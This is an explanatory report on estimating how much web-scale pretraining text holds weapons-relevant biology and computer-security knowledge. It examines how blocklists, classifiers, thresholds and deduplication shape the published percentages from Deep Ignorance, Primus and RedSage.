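# How much of web-scale training text carries weapons-relevant knowledge

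## What is counted, and how a filter produces a percentage

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. A token is usually a word or part of a word. Most of the text comes from the public web, where virology papers, chemistry lecture notes and write-ups of software flaws appear alongside recipes and football scores. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure how much of a corpus is relevant to biological, chemical or computer attacks, usually so they could remove that text and see what the model then failed to learn. Their work raises the questions of how large that share is and what it implies for the model's average loss, the standard measure of how badly it predicts text.

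Web-scale corpora are too large for anyone to answer the first question by reading them. Common Crawl, the non-profit web archive behind most open corpora, holds over 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Developers clean it and remove duplicates before training on it. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, describes one cleaned corpus of 23.6 billion documents and 24 trillion tokens, or roughly a thousand tokens per document. Reading each document for one minute, without stopping, would take one person about 45,000 years. Essential AI instead had a small language model label every document by subject, which took about a week on 512 graphics processors.

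Somebody writes a rule, a machine applies it, and people check a small sample at most. The counts rely heavily on open corpora because commercial developers seldom describe their own. Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI called these developers "incredibly secretive" in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025).

### Three definitions, one inside another

Published papers differ in what their filtering rules are meant to catch, more than a reader would guess from their percentages. The possible targets can be pictured as three sets of text, each inside the one before.

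The widest of the three nested sets is subject text, which is anything about a field. For virology, that includes a newspaper explainer on why the flu vaccine changes every year. The next set is dual-use expert text, which is specialist material that could be used for good or harm, such as a review article on how gene therapists use disabled viruses to carry genes into cells. Researchers study the publishable part of this material, which they call proxy knowledge, as a stand-in for closely related hazardous knowledge. The innermost set is actionable text, which would give someone real help towards a weapon. It can be described safely only in general terms, such as laboratory notes that would get a stalled weapons programme past the step where it had failed.

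The boundaries of weapons-relevant knowledge are hard to draw because the same facts can be used to help or to harm. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of virology, which can help a researcher make a vaccine or an attacker design a pathogen. A document's wording often doesn't show which use it would serve.

Published counts measure subject text or proxy knowledge, mainly because a filter needs examples to learn from and a public collection of actionable text would help attackers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave this reason for using proxies in *The WMDP Benchmark*, and withheld 122 of their own biology questions, which contained sensitive information.

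Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic came closest to the innermost set in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They tried to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They had no labelled documents for comparing their classifiers, so they generated some by having a model without the usual refusals answer questions from the WMDP benchmark. The test therefore again relied on proxy knowledge. They also checked samples of the flagged text and judged them correctly flagged, but they did not report what share of the corpus the filter removed.

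Better examples would also not settle whether a passage helps, because that depends on what its reader already knows and has. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists the contextual nature of harm among the reasons web-scale text is difficult to clean. Actionable text is presumably a small part of the proxy knowledge on the web, but we can't determine how small by counting proxy knowledge.

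### WMDP, the benchmark behind several filters

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a public set of multiple-choice questions with four answers each, so random guessing scores 25%. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions (a preprint had 4,157). *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget, reports 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in computer security and 408 in chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The writers aimed to test knowledge that is a precursor to hazardous knowledge, closely related to it or a component of it.

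Some direct evidence from biology supports using WMDP as a proxy. Li and colleagues gave two models the 122 withheld questions, and both scored about as well on them as on the public biology set. The scores still matched after the team used a technique to erase knowledge from the models. A low WMDP score is therefore fairly informative, but a high score is less so because, as the same team points out, a model may know the facts and still be unable to put them together.

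The multiple-choice format is also a problem. O'Brien and colleagues found that picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. On 405 of those 1,273 questions, all three language models they tested picked the right answer without seeing the question.

The texts that came with the WMDP benchmark matter more for counting than its questions do. In biology, Li and colleagues gathered the research papers they had used to write the questions, and a comparison set of general biology papers. In computer security, they searched a code-hosting site by keyword, had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive technical detail, and kept those that scored 9 or more. A filter trained on such a collection reflects its makers' idea of what belongs in the category. If researchers then judge the filter by how far it lowers a model's WMDP score, a good result shows that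 it found text resembling WMDP, but not necessarily that it found the dangerous text.

### From a definition to a percentage

O'Brien and colleagues published their counting procedure in unusual detail. Their category was biology proxy knowledge, as defined in WMDP. They started with 24,453 papers inside the category and 66,360 general biology papers outside it as labelled examples.

These were all scientific papers, which make up little of the web. A filter trained only on them might miss the same knowledge in a lecture transcript. The team therefore had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added about 75,000 ordinary web documents, labeled by a larger model, to the training data.

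There are two common types of filter. A blocklist is a list of terms, and the filter flags any document that contains enough of them. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract specialist terms from 15,231 of the papers, then asked it whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. They also dropped terms that appeared too often in general biology. This left 6,178 terms, and the filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them. Matching words takes little compute, but it ignores context, so it can flag a hospital newsletter that contains two of the terms.

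A classifier is a trained model that scores how likely a text is to belong to the category. It takes more compute than a blocklist but can consider the surrounding sentences. O'Brien and colleagues trained one on 198,184 documents. In their two-stage version, they ran it only on documents the blocklist had flagged. It scored long documents in chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored high enough, so long documents had more chances to be flagged than short ones.

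A filter flags a document when its score is above a threshold that the researchers choose. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105, while Chen and colleagues reported their main result at 0.939. These thresholds don't show which filter was stricter, because each classifier has its own scale.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For most of their experiments, they chose the filter threshold that best balanced missed medical text against false alarms. In one experiment, they instead chose what proportion of tokens to remove, from 3% to 50%, and set the threshold to match. Those percentages therefore don't measure how much medical text the corpus held.

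The filter then runs over the corpus, and the percentage is the flagged text divided by the total. Developers often repeat their better documents during training, so the result can depend on whether a repeated document is counted once or every time it appears. In the corpus behind *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on aligning models from the start of pretraining, documents recur two to seven times, but the paper counts each document once in its figure for harmful text.

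The percentage also depends on whether documents or tokens are counted. If a filter flags 10 documents in 1,000, and each is ten times as long as an unflagged one, it has flagged 1% of the documents and about 9% of the tokens. Some papers give both counts. *RedSage* (2026), a paper on a computer-security model, reports that its classifier flagged about 125 million web documents, or 89.8 billion tokens.

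A count of whole documents can also miss knowledge scattered through text about something else. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from stray sentences inside English documents, even though a count of French documents would have been near zero. For this reason, Rathi and Radford labelled individual tokens.

### What the filter gets wrong

This division gives the flagged share, the fraction of the corpus that the filter marks, rightly or wrongly. People usually want the hazardous share, the fraction that meets the stated definition. An invented example of 1,000 documents shows how much the two can differ.

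| | In the category | Not in the category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The hazardous share is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The flagged share is 67 in 1,000, or 6.7%. Three further numbers describe the filter:

- Recall is the fraction of texts in the category that the filter flags: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- Precision is the fraction of flagged texts that truly belong: 18 of 67, or about 27%.
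- The false-positive rate is the fraction of texts outside the category that the filter flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.

Most of the flags are wrong, even with a false-positive rate of only 5%, because the texts outside the category outnumber those inside it by 49 to 1. If none of the 1,000 documents had belonged to the category, the filter would still have flagged about 50 of them. Rare categories always have this problem, and every kind of weapons-relevant text is rare. Even mathematics, a whole school subject, makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl according to the labels in *Essential-Web v1.0*.

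With a lower threshold, the filter might catch all 20 documents in the category but also flag 98 others. Recall would then rise to 100%, precision would drop to 17%, and the flagged share of the same set of documents would rise from 6.7% to 11.8%.

Real filters can do much worse than the invented one. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* includes an audit of a classifier for harmful content in general. Of 975 documents the classifier had rated severe, the audit confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% to be benign. Typical false alarms included spam, source code, domain-registration records and chemical safety data sheets. Here too, the result depends partly on the definition. If the test had been harm of any degree, up to 39% of the flags might have been correct.

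### Average loss

The second question needs a measure of how well a model predicts text. At each position in a text the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the unit is the nat. Average loss is the mean over all N tokens:

average loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

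If a model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, their losses are 0.69 and 2.30 nats, and the average loss is 1.50 nats. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, or about 4.5 here.

Researchers can take the average over a whole corpus or over the text of one subject. Rathi and Radford measured it separately on medical articles, biology articles and papers from unrelated fields, so they could see a model get worse at medicine while staying about as good at the rest. The average over a whole corpus weights every token equally, so a subject's effect on it depends on its share of the tokens, not its share of the documents.

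## Biology: one corpus counted with three filters

O'Brien and colleagues ran their biology filters over 409,935,485 web documents, or about 500 billion tokens. The blocklist alone flagged 8.42% of the documents. A classifier then scored the flagged documents, and only those above 0.5 stayed flagged, which reduced the share to 0.94% of all documents. Because the text was the same, the ninefold difference comes entirely from the choice of filter.

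The corpus was a deduplicated copy of DCLM, an open collection of English web pages. DCLM's makers had already used a model to select pages for quality, so it may contain more expert writing than the raw web. The team also filtered a smaller collection of 50 billion tokens in about 89 million documents. They used it for annealing, a short final stage of pretraining on a mix with more selected text. Half of the tokens came from additional DCLM pages, 23% came from scientific papers, and nearly all the rest came from instruction-following exercises, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The team included a lot of science so that their unfiltered model would do well on the WMDP biology questions, making any effect of filtering easier to see.

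### Building the blocklist

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extracted the blocklist's terms from 15,231 of WMDP's proxy papers, and the team set others aside for tuning and testing. The paper's main text instead gives all 24,453 papers as the source. Using the smaller set would make the test fairer, since a blocklist built from the test papers would match them too easily.

To drop terms that were too common in general biology, the team kept a term only if proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences across proxy and general biology papers. A term that appeared in 50 proxy papers and 50 general ones would stay on the list, while one that appeared in 30 and 70 would be dropped. The team chose this cut-off after trying several on the tuning papers. The appendix also describes the measure as proxy papers divided by general papers, in which case the cut-off would correspond to a proxy share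 of about 29%.

Either way, the rule is lenient, because a term can count towards a flag even if it occurs more often in ordinary biology papers than in proxy papers. The paper prints a random sample of 100 terms, including routine laboratory supplies, immune system components and the name of a computational discipline. The rule also compares biology papers only with other biology papers. It does not account for how often a term appears in newspapers or on government websites, where some virology terms became common in 2020.

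The final list has 6,178 terms, and the filter flags any document that contains at least two of them, regardless of length. A 300-page thesis is therefore far more likely to be flagged than a 300-word abstract on the same subject. In the pretraining corpus, this first pass left only about 34.5 million documents for the slower classifier to process. A complete filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs.

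### Training the classifier

The second-stage classifier was a version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model. Its 198,184 training documents came from three sources.

| Source of training documents | Proxy knowledge | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and other texts supplied with WMDP | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Versions of papers rewritten by a language model | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web documents labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 |
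| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

The "other text" included WMDP's material on offensive computer security, as well as texts on chemistry, physics, economics and law, so the classifier learned to give low scores to weapons-relevant text from other fields. A low score means only that a document does not resemble the targeted kind of biology.

The web documents are the most useful for judging the counts, because the team drew them all from documents the blocklist had flagged. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74,865 web documents, including those held back for tuning and testing, and judged 8,538 of them, or 11%, to contain proxy knowledge. If its labels are right and the sample was typical, nearly nine in ten of the blocklist's flags on web text were false positives.

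At a threshold of 0.5, the finished classifier confirmed almost the same proportion of the blocklist's flags across the whole corpus (0.94 out of 8.42, also 11%). That match adds little independent evidence, because the classifier was trained on Llama's labels. If Llama labeled too much or too little text as proxy knowledge, the classifier probably does the same.

ModernBERT can read up to 8,192 tokens at once, and the average document in the pretraining corpus has about 1,200, so most documents fit in one piece. Longer documents are split into chunks, and a single high-scoring chunk flags the whole document, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of chunks. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of chunks, independently of one another, a ten-chunk document with no proxy knowledge would have an almost 10% chance of being flagged.

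The team used two thresholds for the classifier's score, which runs from 0 to 1. A threshold of 0.5 keeps a flag when the classifier rates proxy knowledge as more likely than not. Their main experiments used 0.0105, which keeps a flag even when the classifier rates that chance at just over 1%. They described 0.0105 as the setting that removed about 5% of the annealing mix, and they did little further tuning because they wanted to avoid fitting the filter too closely to their tests. The resulting share therefore depends at least partly on how much text they were willing to remove.

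### The counts

The percentages below are the published ones, and the document numbers follow from them by multiplication.

| Filter | Pretraining corpus | Annealing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 8.42% (34.5 million) | 9.36% (8.3 million) |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | not published | 4.96% (4.4 million) |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% (3.9 million) | 2.02% (1.8 million) |

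These are shares of documents, not tokens. O'Brien and colleagues kept the same figures in the 2026 conference version of the paper.

The empty cell is odd, because the team did filter the pretraining corpus at 0.0105 and released models trained on the result. The model list on the page for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* calls this setting the "weak filter" but doesn't list the share of text removed. Readers can't calculate the share by comparing the text before and after filtering either, because the pretraining corpus that O'Brien and colleagues released is the unfiltered one, and as a precaution they withheld the documents they had removed.

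The missing figure must lie between 0.94% and 8.42%, because the lower threshold keeps every flag that the higher one keeps, and the classifier only receives documents that the blocklist has flagged. The annealing results allow two rough guesses. In the annealing mix, the classifier kept 53% of the blocklist's flags at a threshold of 0.0105, and the same proportion in the pretraining corpus would give about 4.5%. It also flagged about 2.5 times as many documents at 0.0105 as at 0.5, and the same ratio in the pretraining corpus would give about 2.3%. The lower guess seems more plausible, because at 0.5 the classifier kept only half as large a proportion of the blocklist's flags in the pretraining corpus as in the annealing mix.

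That difference also explains why the spread between filters is smaller in the annealing mix, a factor of 4.6 instead of nine. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier confirmed 22% of the blocklist's flags there, against 11% in the web corpus. Two specialist terms in a scientific paper usually mean the paper is about the subject, while on a web page they may come from a passing mention, in which case the classifier can discard the flag.

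The share of documents the blocklist flagged rose only from 8.42% to 9.36% between the two collections, although scientific papers make up about 35% of the documents in the annealing mix. This is likely because the papers are short. They average only about 370 tokens, which suggests that many are abstracts, while the web pages average about 1,200. A short text is less likely to contain two listed terms, so the blocklist could miss an abstract but flag the full paper.

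### How well the blocklist did in tests

O'Brien and colleagues reported two tests of the blocklist on labelled documents. They reported no precision or recall for the classifier.

| Test documents | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP texts and rewritten versions | 58.28% | 98.02% |
| The same, with web documents added | 44.02% | 98.21% |

Based on this evidence, the team suggested that the blocklist was probably catching the vast majority of proxy documents. That conclusion holds for documents like those tested but may not extend to web text.

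Going by the test split in the appendix, three-quarters of the proxy documents in the first test (7,338 of 9,782) were model-written versions of papers. For the lecture versions, the team told the model to keep all technical terminology, which is what a blocklist matches. The test therefore shows that the blocklist can find expert vocabulary in a different format, but it gives little idea of how the blocklist would handle the same knowledge written in plain words.

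The second test has a bigger problem, because the blocklist had already flagged all of its web documents and so could not miss any of them. The published numbers fit this closely. The test split contains 1,027 web documents labelled as proxy knowledge and 6,637 labelled as something else, and moving from the first test to the second adds about 1,027 correct flags and 6,636 false alarms. The slight rise in recall follows from how the team chose the documents, and recall on ordinary web text remains unmeasured.

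The precision figures don't apply to the corpus either. Proxy documents made up 43% of the first test, a far larger share than anyone would expect on the web. The published results imply that the blocklist flagged about 6,900 of the 12,884 other documents in that test, a false-positive rate of 53%. In the pretraining corpus it flagged only 8.42% of all documents. The test was much harder because most of the other documents were general biology papers, which share a lot of vocabulary with the proxy papers.

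The team said they had not measured the filters' accuracy on the pretraining or annealing data, because large amounts of text are difficult to label. They inferred sufficient recall from the low WMDP scores of models trained on the filtered text. They also wrote that their filters "likely have high false-positive rates".

### What the filters flagged by mistake

To see what kind of text they were removing, the team read a few randomly chosen documents from each source in the annealing mix. All of these had passed both stages, the blocklist and the classifier at 0.0105. The paper prints two documents from each of six sources, and at least four of the twelve have nothing to do with biology:

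- a report on oil prices that mentions a new coronavirus variant
- a Wikipedia page about a 2020 college basketball tournament, which the organisers cancelled because of the pandemic
- a programming question about protecting software from reverse engineering
- a set of French translation exercises, one of which concerns drought monitoring

The pandemic was a common cause of false alarms in the web pages and on Wikipedia. Articles about its economic or social effects can contain enough medical vocabulary to trigger the blocklist, and the classifier's threshold is low enough that even a weak score keeps them flagged. The team suspected that the classifier had trouble with the translation exercises because they had trained it only on English. They offered no explanation for the programming question, but some blocklist terms are short laboratory codes that might also appear in software text by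 coincidence.

Other examples are about biology but still seem remote from weapons. They include a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease, a study of blood samples from hepatitis B patients and a Wikipedia entry on combining antibiotics. Whether these count as errors depends on where you draw the line between proxy knowledge and ordinary medicine. A hospital researcher would probably call all three false alarms, but someone who wanted a model to know as little as possible about infectious disease might not.

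The vast majority of flags in the annealing mix came from scientific papers and web pages. The two filters mostly agreed on documents from these sources, but on Stack Exchange the classifier cleared a large part of what the blocklist had flagged. The team still judged most of the flagged Stack Exchange documents they looked at to be false positives.

The paper shows the numbers for each source only in a chart, but the published totals limit how many scientific papers the blocklist could have flagged. If the blocklist flagged web pages in the annealing mix at the same rate as in pretraining, web pages account for about 1.7 million of the mix's 8.3 million flags. Even if all the remaining flags were on scientific papers, the blocklist would have flagged only about 21% of those papers, so most apparently passed without further review.

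In the 2026 version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues also tested how much proxy knowledge the flagged text contained. They trained finished models further on the 80,000 flagged annealing documents with the highest classifier scores. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal number of tokens from the WMDP papers. The WMDP papers raised scores on the biology questions noticeably more, especially when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

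This comparison favours the WMDP papers, because the benchmark's writers drew their questions from that collection. It still suggests that papers chosen by experts had more of the target knowledge per token than even the flagged documents the classifier was surest about, which made up fewer than 2% of the 4.4 million. These high-confidence documents averaged about 1,900 tokens each, over three times the average for the annealing mix. If other flagged documents are also longer than average, the flagged share of tokens is higher than the flagged share of documents.

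### Why these filters give a poor estimate of prevalence

The team designed the filters to remove text, and deliberately chose to remove too much rather than too little, because a missed document might teach the model something they wanted it not to know, while wrongly removing a page about basketball does almost no harm. In their blog post about the work, O'Brien and colleagues said they were surprised by how little harm it did to remove roughly a tenth of the training data. This led them to think that filtering too little is a more common concern than filtering too much.

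Accepting many false alarms to avoid a few misses is sensible when filtering data to train a model, but it makes an estimate of prevalence too high, especially for a rare category. The estimate is accurate only if the number of false alarms roughly equals the number of missed documents.

The blocklist's 8.42% is consistent with very different amounts of proxy knowledge in the corpus. If 1% of the corpus contained proxy knowledge and the blocklist caught 98% of it, correct flags would account for 0.98 percentage points of the total and false alarms for the other 7.44. If only 0.1% contained it, at the same catch rate, correct flags would account for about 0.1 points and false alarms for 8.32. The false-positive rate would be 7.5% in the first case and 8.3% in the second, so telling them apart would require knowing that rate on web text to within a fraction of a percentage point, which the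 tests on biology papers can't establish.

The 0.94% from the stricter setting is a better starting point, since the classifier takes context into account and the threshold of 0.5 favors removal less heavily. The figure could still be too high or too low. Some of the 3.9 million flagged documents are surely false alarms, but the classifier also never checked the 375 million documents that the blocklist passed. If one in 200 of those contained proxy knowledge, that would be another 1.9 million documents, about half as many as the stricter filter flagged.

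Experts could directly estimate the share of documents containing proxy knowledge with much less labelling than the team's training set took. If they read 5,000 documents chosen at random from the corpus and found proxy knowledge in 50, they could estimate the share at roughly 0.7% to 1.3%, provided they agreed on what counted as proxy knowledge.

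## Computer security: two classifiers applied to the same web corpus

The best-documented counts for computer security come from two teams that were training models to help security analysts. Both searched the web for suitable text, and their papers give the flagged shares as a by-product. Unlike O'Brien and colleagues, who preferred to flag too much because they wanted to remove text, these teams wanted to keep what they flagged.

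Two teams searched FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages from Common Crawl with about 15 trillion tokens. *PRIMUS* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter from the security company Trend Micro that flagged 15.3 billion tokens, or about 0.10%. The filter in *RedSage* flagged nearly six times as many tokens.

| | Primus | *RedSage* |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | TinyBERT | ModernBERT-base |
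| Source of security examples | hand-collected security text | forum posts and papers, labelled by category, tag or keyword |
| Threshold | 0.003 | not given |
| Flagged documents | 20.3 million | 125 million |
| Flagged tokens | 15.3 billion | 89.8 billion |
| Tokens per flagged document | 752 | 718 |

Both filters look for subject text, so a bank's advice on choosing a password could count, and so could a working attack.

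### What each classifier learned from

Yu and colleagues started with 674,848 security texts collected from sources they trusted. About 83% are short entries on known software flaws, averaging 175 tokens each. Another 11% are pages from security companies' websites, which can include product descriptions and company profiles. Only 2,946 are blog posts or news articles, although a web search would presumably turn up many.

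For negative examples, the team took about 6.7 million random pages from FineWeb, ten times the number of positive examples, without checking whether any were about security. This shortcut is common when a subject is rare, but it mislabels some pages. If the share reported in *RedSage* is right, about 34,000 of the random pages were about security, more than ten times the number of blog posts and news articles among the positive examples. The classifier would then have learned to give low scores to the kind of page it was supposed to find.

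*RedSage* used an existing collection of 9.27 million labelled texts from Reddit, Stack Exchange and the preprint site arXiv, and kept 4.62 million after dropping very short ones. The labels came from forum categories, tags and keywords. Such labels are easy to collect and cover informal writing, but they reflect where someone posted a text more than its content, so a thread about job interviews in a security forum would probably be labelled as security.

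That team tested its classifier on about 2,460 web articles and reported 93.8% precision, 90.2% recall and 97.3% accuracy. These scores imply that about 17% of the test articles were about security and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.2% of the others. Its false-positive rate on FineWeb must have been lower, because it flagged only 0.51% of all documents there. Most web pages are presumably easier to rule out than the test articles were. But if it wrongly flagged even one non-security page in 400, about half of its flags would be false positives, so the 93.8% precision can't be assumed to hold on the web.

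### The unexplained 0.77%

The text of *RedSage* says that about 0.77% of FineWeb was flagged, but this figure doesn't follow from any of the totals in the paper. An appendix table lists 24.5 billion documents and 17.2 trillion tokens in the version of FineWeb that the team searched, with 0.51% of documents and 0.52% of tokens flagged. The main text says FineWeb has about 15 trillion tokens, which would make the flagged share 0.60% of tokens.

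The choice between counting documents and counting tokens doesn't explain the difference, because flagged pages are about as long as the average FineWeb page (718 tokens against 702). File size doesn't explain it either, since the flagged text would take up about 0.57% of the corpus's stored size, judging by the files the team released.

A share of 0.77% would require a corpus of about 11.7 trillion tokens. The team's final training set contains 11.7 billion, so someone may have divided by the wrong number. The figure could also be an average of the shares in individual crawls, which would give small crawls as much weight as large ones. Both explanations are guesses. The 0.52% figure is better to use because the table shows the numbers used to calculate it.

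### How the threshold moves Primus's share

Yu and colleagues scored every FineWeb page from 0 to 1. To choose a cutoff, they divided the scores into bands, with narrower bands at the low end where most pages were, and drew 50 random texts from each. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check whether each text was about computer security. GPT-4o classified more than 60% of the texts in the higher bands as computer security, but less than half of those scoring below 0.003.

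The team set the threshold at 0.003 because it wanted most of its training text to be about security. The dataset card for Trend Micro's *Primus-FineWeb* gives the same reason. The paper also reports counts for a much stricter threshold.

| Threshold | Flagged tokens | Share of 15 trillion | Tokens after removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 15.30 billion | 0.102% | 2.57 billion |
| 0.9 | 1.21 billion | 0.008% | 0.23 billion |

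The same classifier therefore gives shares that differ by a factor of almost 13. About 92% of the flagged tokens are on pages that scored between 0.003 and 0.9, so Primus's share depends mostly on pages the classifier was less than sure about. The scores can't be read as probabilities, since GPT-4o judged around half of the pages with scores close to 0.003 to be about security.

The checks give a rough lower bound on the true share. If at least half of the flagged text was about security, security text makes up at least 0.05% of FineWeb. This estimate relies on GPT-4o's judgement, and a sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points when the true rate is one half. Relevance could therefore fall below 50% at a threshold some distance from 0.003, in a range where a small change in the threshold adds a lot of text.

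An upper limit is harder to estimate, because the volume of text grows quickly as the classifier score falls. If one in 200 of the tokens that Primus left out came from pages about security, that would add about 75 billion tokens, enough to close the gap with *RedSage*. The checks were too small to rule this out. If one page in 200 were about security, a random sample of 50 pages would have a 78% chance of containing none.

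### Where the sixfold gap comes from

Different versions of the corpus may explain a little of the gap. *RedSage* used 104 crawls from summer 2013 to December 2024, totaling 17.2 trillion tokens. If Primus used the earlier 15-trillion-token version, it had about 13% less text to search.

Newer crawls may also contain more security text. *RedSage* reports that the share of text its classifier flagged rose steadily from crawl to crawl, and interprets this as evidence that security is a growing subject on the web. That may be right, but the increase could also arise because Common Crawl doesn't visit the same sites every time, or because the classifier recognises the vocabulary of recent years better than that of 2013. Even if the 2.2 trillion extra tokens had twice the average share of security text, the *RedSage* classifier would still have flagged about 67 billion tokens in the remaining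 15 trillion, more than four times Primus's count.

The gap is about the same whether measured in documents or tokens. The teams also seem to count tokens the same way, since both papers report 68.2 million tokens for the roughly 80,000 pages that *RedSage* reused from Yu and colleagues' collection.

The threshold is unlikely to explain the gap, because Primus's was already very lenient on its own scale. At 0.9, Primus would have flagged about a seventy-fourth as many tokens as RedSage. The gap probably comes from the classifiers themselves, mainly their training examples. Primus's classifier was trained mostly on vulnerability entries and company pages, with some security pages mislabelled as ordinary text, so it would tend to miss ordinary writing about security. RedSage's was trained on millions of forum posts, including loosely related ones, so it would tend to flag too much. The true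 share of security text may well lie between the two figures. RedSage's model, ModernBERT, is also larger and more capable, but neither team tried both models on the same labels, so the effect of that difference is unknown.

The higher figure may be too high, since it would make computer security as common as mathematics, which makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl by Essential AI's labels. That comparison is loose, because the labels came from a different model and a different selection of pages. Reading some of the flagged pages would be a better test. The released part of the dataset (*RedSage-CFW*; Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) includes each page's address and classifier score, so other researchers could repeat the check that Yu and colleagues made with GPT-4o.

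### What removing duplicates does to a share

FineWeb contains many duplicate pages. Its makers removed duplicates within each crawl but not across crawls, because models trained on data deduplicated this way did better in their tests. A page that stayed online for years can therefore appear dozens of times.

Both security teams removed these copies with a method called MinHash, which computes 112 short fingerprints from the word sequences in each document and sorts them into 14 groups of eight. If two documents match on all eight fingerprints in any group, they count as duplicates. For two documents whose word sequences overlap by a fraction s, the chance of this is

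1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which is about 77% for an overlap of three-quarters and 5% for an overlap of one half.

Deduplication shrank Primus by 83%, from 15.3 billion tokens to 2.57 billion, which implies about six copies of each page on average. The stricter set shrank by 81%, so high-scoring pages had nearly as many copies.

The *RedSage* set seems to have shrunk much less, by 47.9% in tokens and 58.4% in documents. These percentages are misleading because they compare the original security text (89.8 billion tokens) with a final mixture (46.8 billion tokens) that also contains general educational text. The team added that text before removing duplicates, to stop the model from forgetting other subjects.

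The figures can be roughly corrected for the added educational text, which equaled 30% of the security text, or about 27 billion tokens. The team drew it in 20 separate samples from a pool of 100 billion tokens, so some documents were repeated, and removing the repeats would have left about 24 billion tokens. The rest of the remaining text, about 23 billion tokens, would be security text, a quarter of the original amount. The average document also grew from 718 to 900 tokens, while removing duplicates from Primus hardly changed the average, which suggests that longer educational documents made up much of what remained. If the educational text contained other duplicates, more security text survived than estimated here. Otherwise the loss was about 75%, fairly close to Primus's 83%.

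Dividing these smaller sets by the original size of FineWeb would be a mistake. For Primus, this gives 0.017%, but the numerator counts each page once while the denominator counts every copy. The summary table in *RedSage* has the same problem. It lists the mixture as 0.27% of FineWeb's tokens, a figure that also includes the added general text.

A fair estimate of the share after removing duplicates requires deduplicating the whole corpus in the same way, and neither paper reports such an estimate. If deduplication shrank all of FineWeb by 83%, Primus's share would stay at 0.10%. If it shrank FineWeb only to 5 trillion tokens, the share would fall to about 0.05%, because security pages would have had more copies than other pages.

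The relevant share depends on how a developer trains the model. Training on FineWeb as published includes every copy of a duplicated document, so the share before removing duplicates applies. The security figures are therefore hard to compare with the biology figures, which came from a deduplicated corpus.

Extra copies of a page probably teach a model less than new pages do. Yu and colleagues trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each on 0.23 billion tokens of security text, with duplicates removed for only one of them. The model trained without duplicates did significantly better on multiple-choice security questions. Both runs went through their text twice, so the other model saw some pages many times and had fewer distinct pages to learn from. A flagged share that counts duplicates therefore overstates how much distinct knowledge the text holds.

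Primus's filtered web text contains 2.57 billion tokens after duplicates are removed, according to both the Primus paper and the dataset card. *RedSage* gives 2.75 billion in its text but 2.57 billion in a table. The larger figure is probably the total amount of training text, since adding the 0.19 billion tokens of hand-collected text gives 2.76 billion, and Trend Micro's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page reports 2.77 billion for the text used to train its base model. Someone may also have swapped two digits.

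### How much of it is about attacking

Neither filter separates attack techniques from the rest of the subject. The dataset card for *RedSage-CFW* warns that the text may include offensive knowledge, such as methods that security testers use to break into systems, and that someone could misuse it. The card doesn't estimate how much of the text contains such knowledge.

Much of this material is also useful to defenders. Administrators use notices about software flaws to decide what to patch, while attackers can use them to decide which unpatched systems to look for. A tester's account of breaking into a practice machine can show defenders what traces such an attack leaves.

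*MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026) built a training set for security analysis from both offensive and defensive material, including catalogues of attack patterns, rules for detecting intrusions, scripted imitations of real attacks and guidance on securing systems. A language model rewrote the vulnerability records to emphasise how severe each vulnerability was and how to fix it. The records already contained these facts, and the rewriting changed only the emphasis. A filter meant to keep defensive text and remove offensive text would have trouble separating the original records from the rewritten ones.

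The hand-collected part of the *RedSage* training data does have categories, and they give a rough idea of the split.

| Category | Documents | Tokens (millions) | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| General security knowledge | 6,924 | 16.4 | 11% |
| Security frameworks | 3,715 | 10.5 | 7% |
| Offensive skills | 4,032 | 37.8 | 25% |
| Command-line manuals | 12,943 | 78.9 | 53% |
| Documentation for security-testing tools | 1,023 | 6.3 | 4% |

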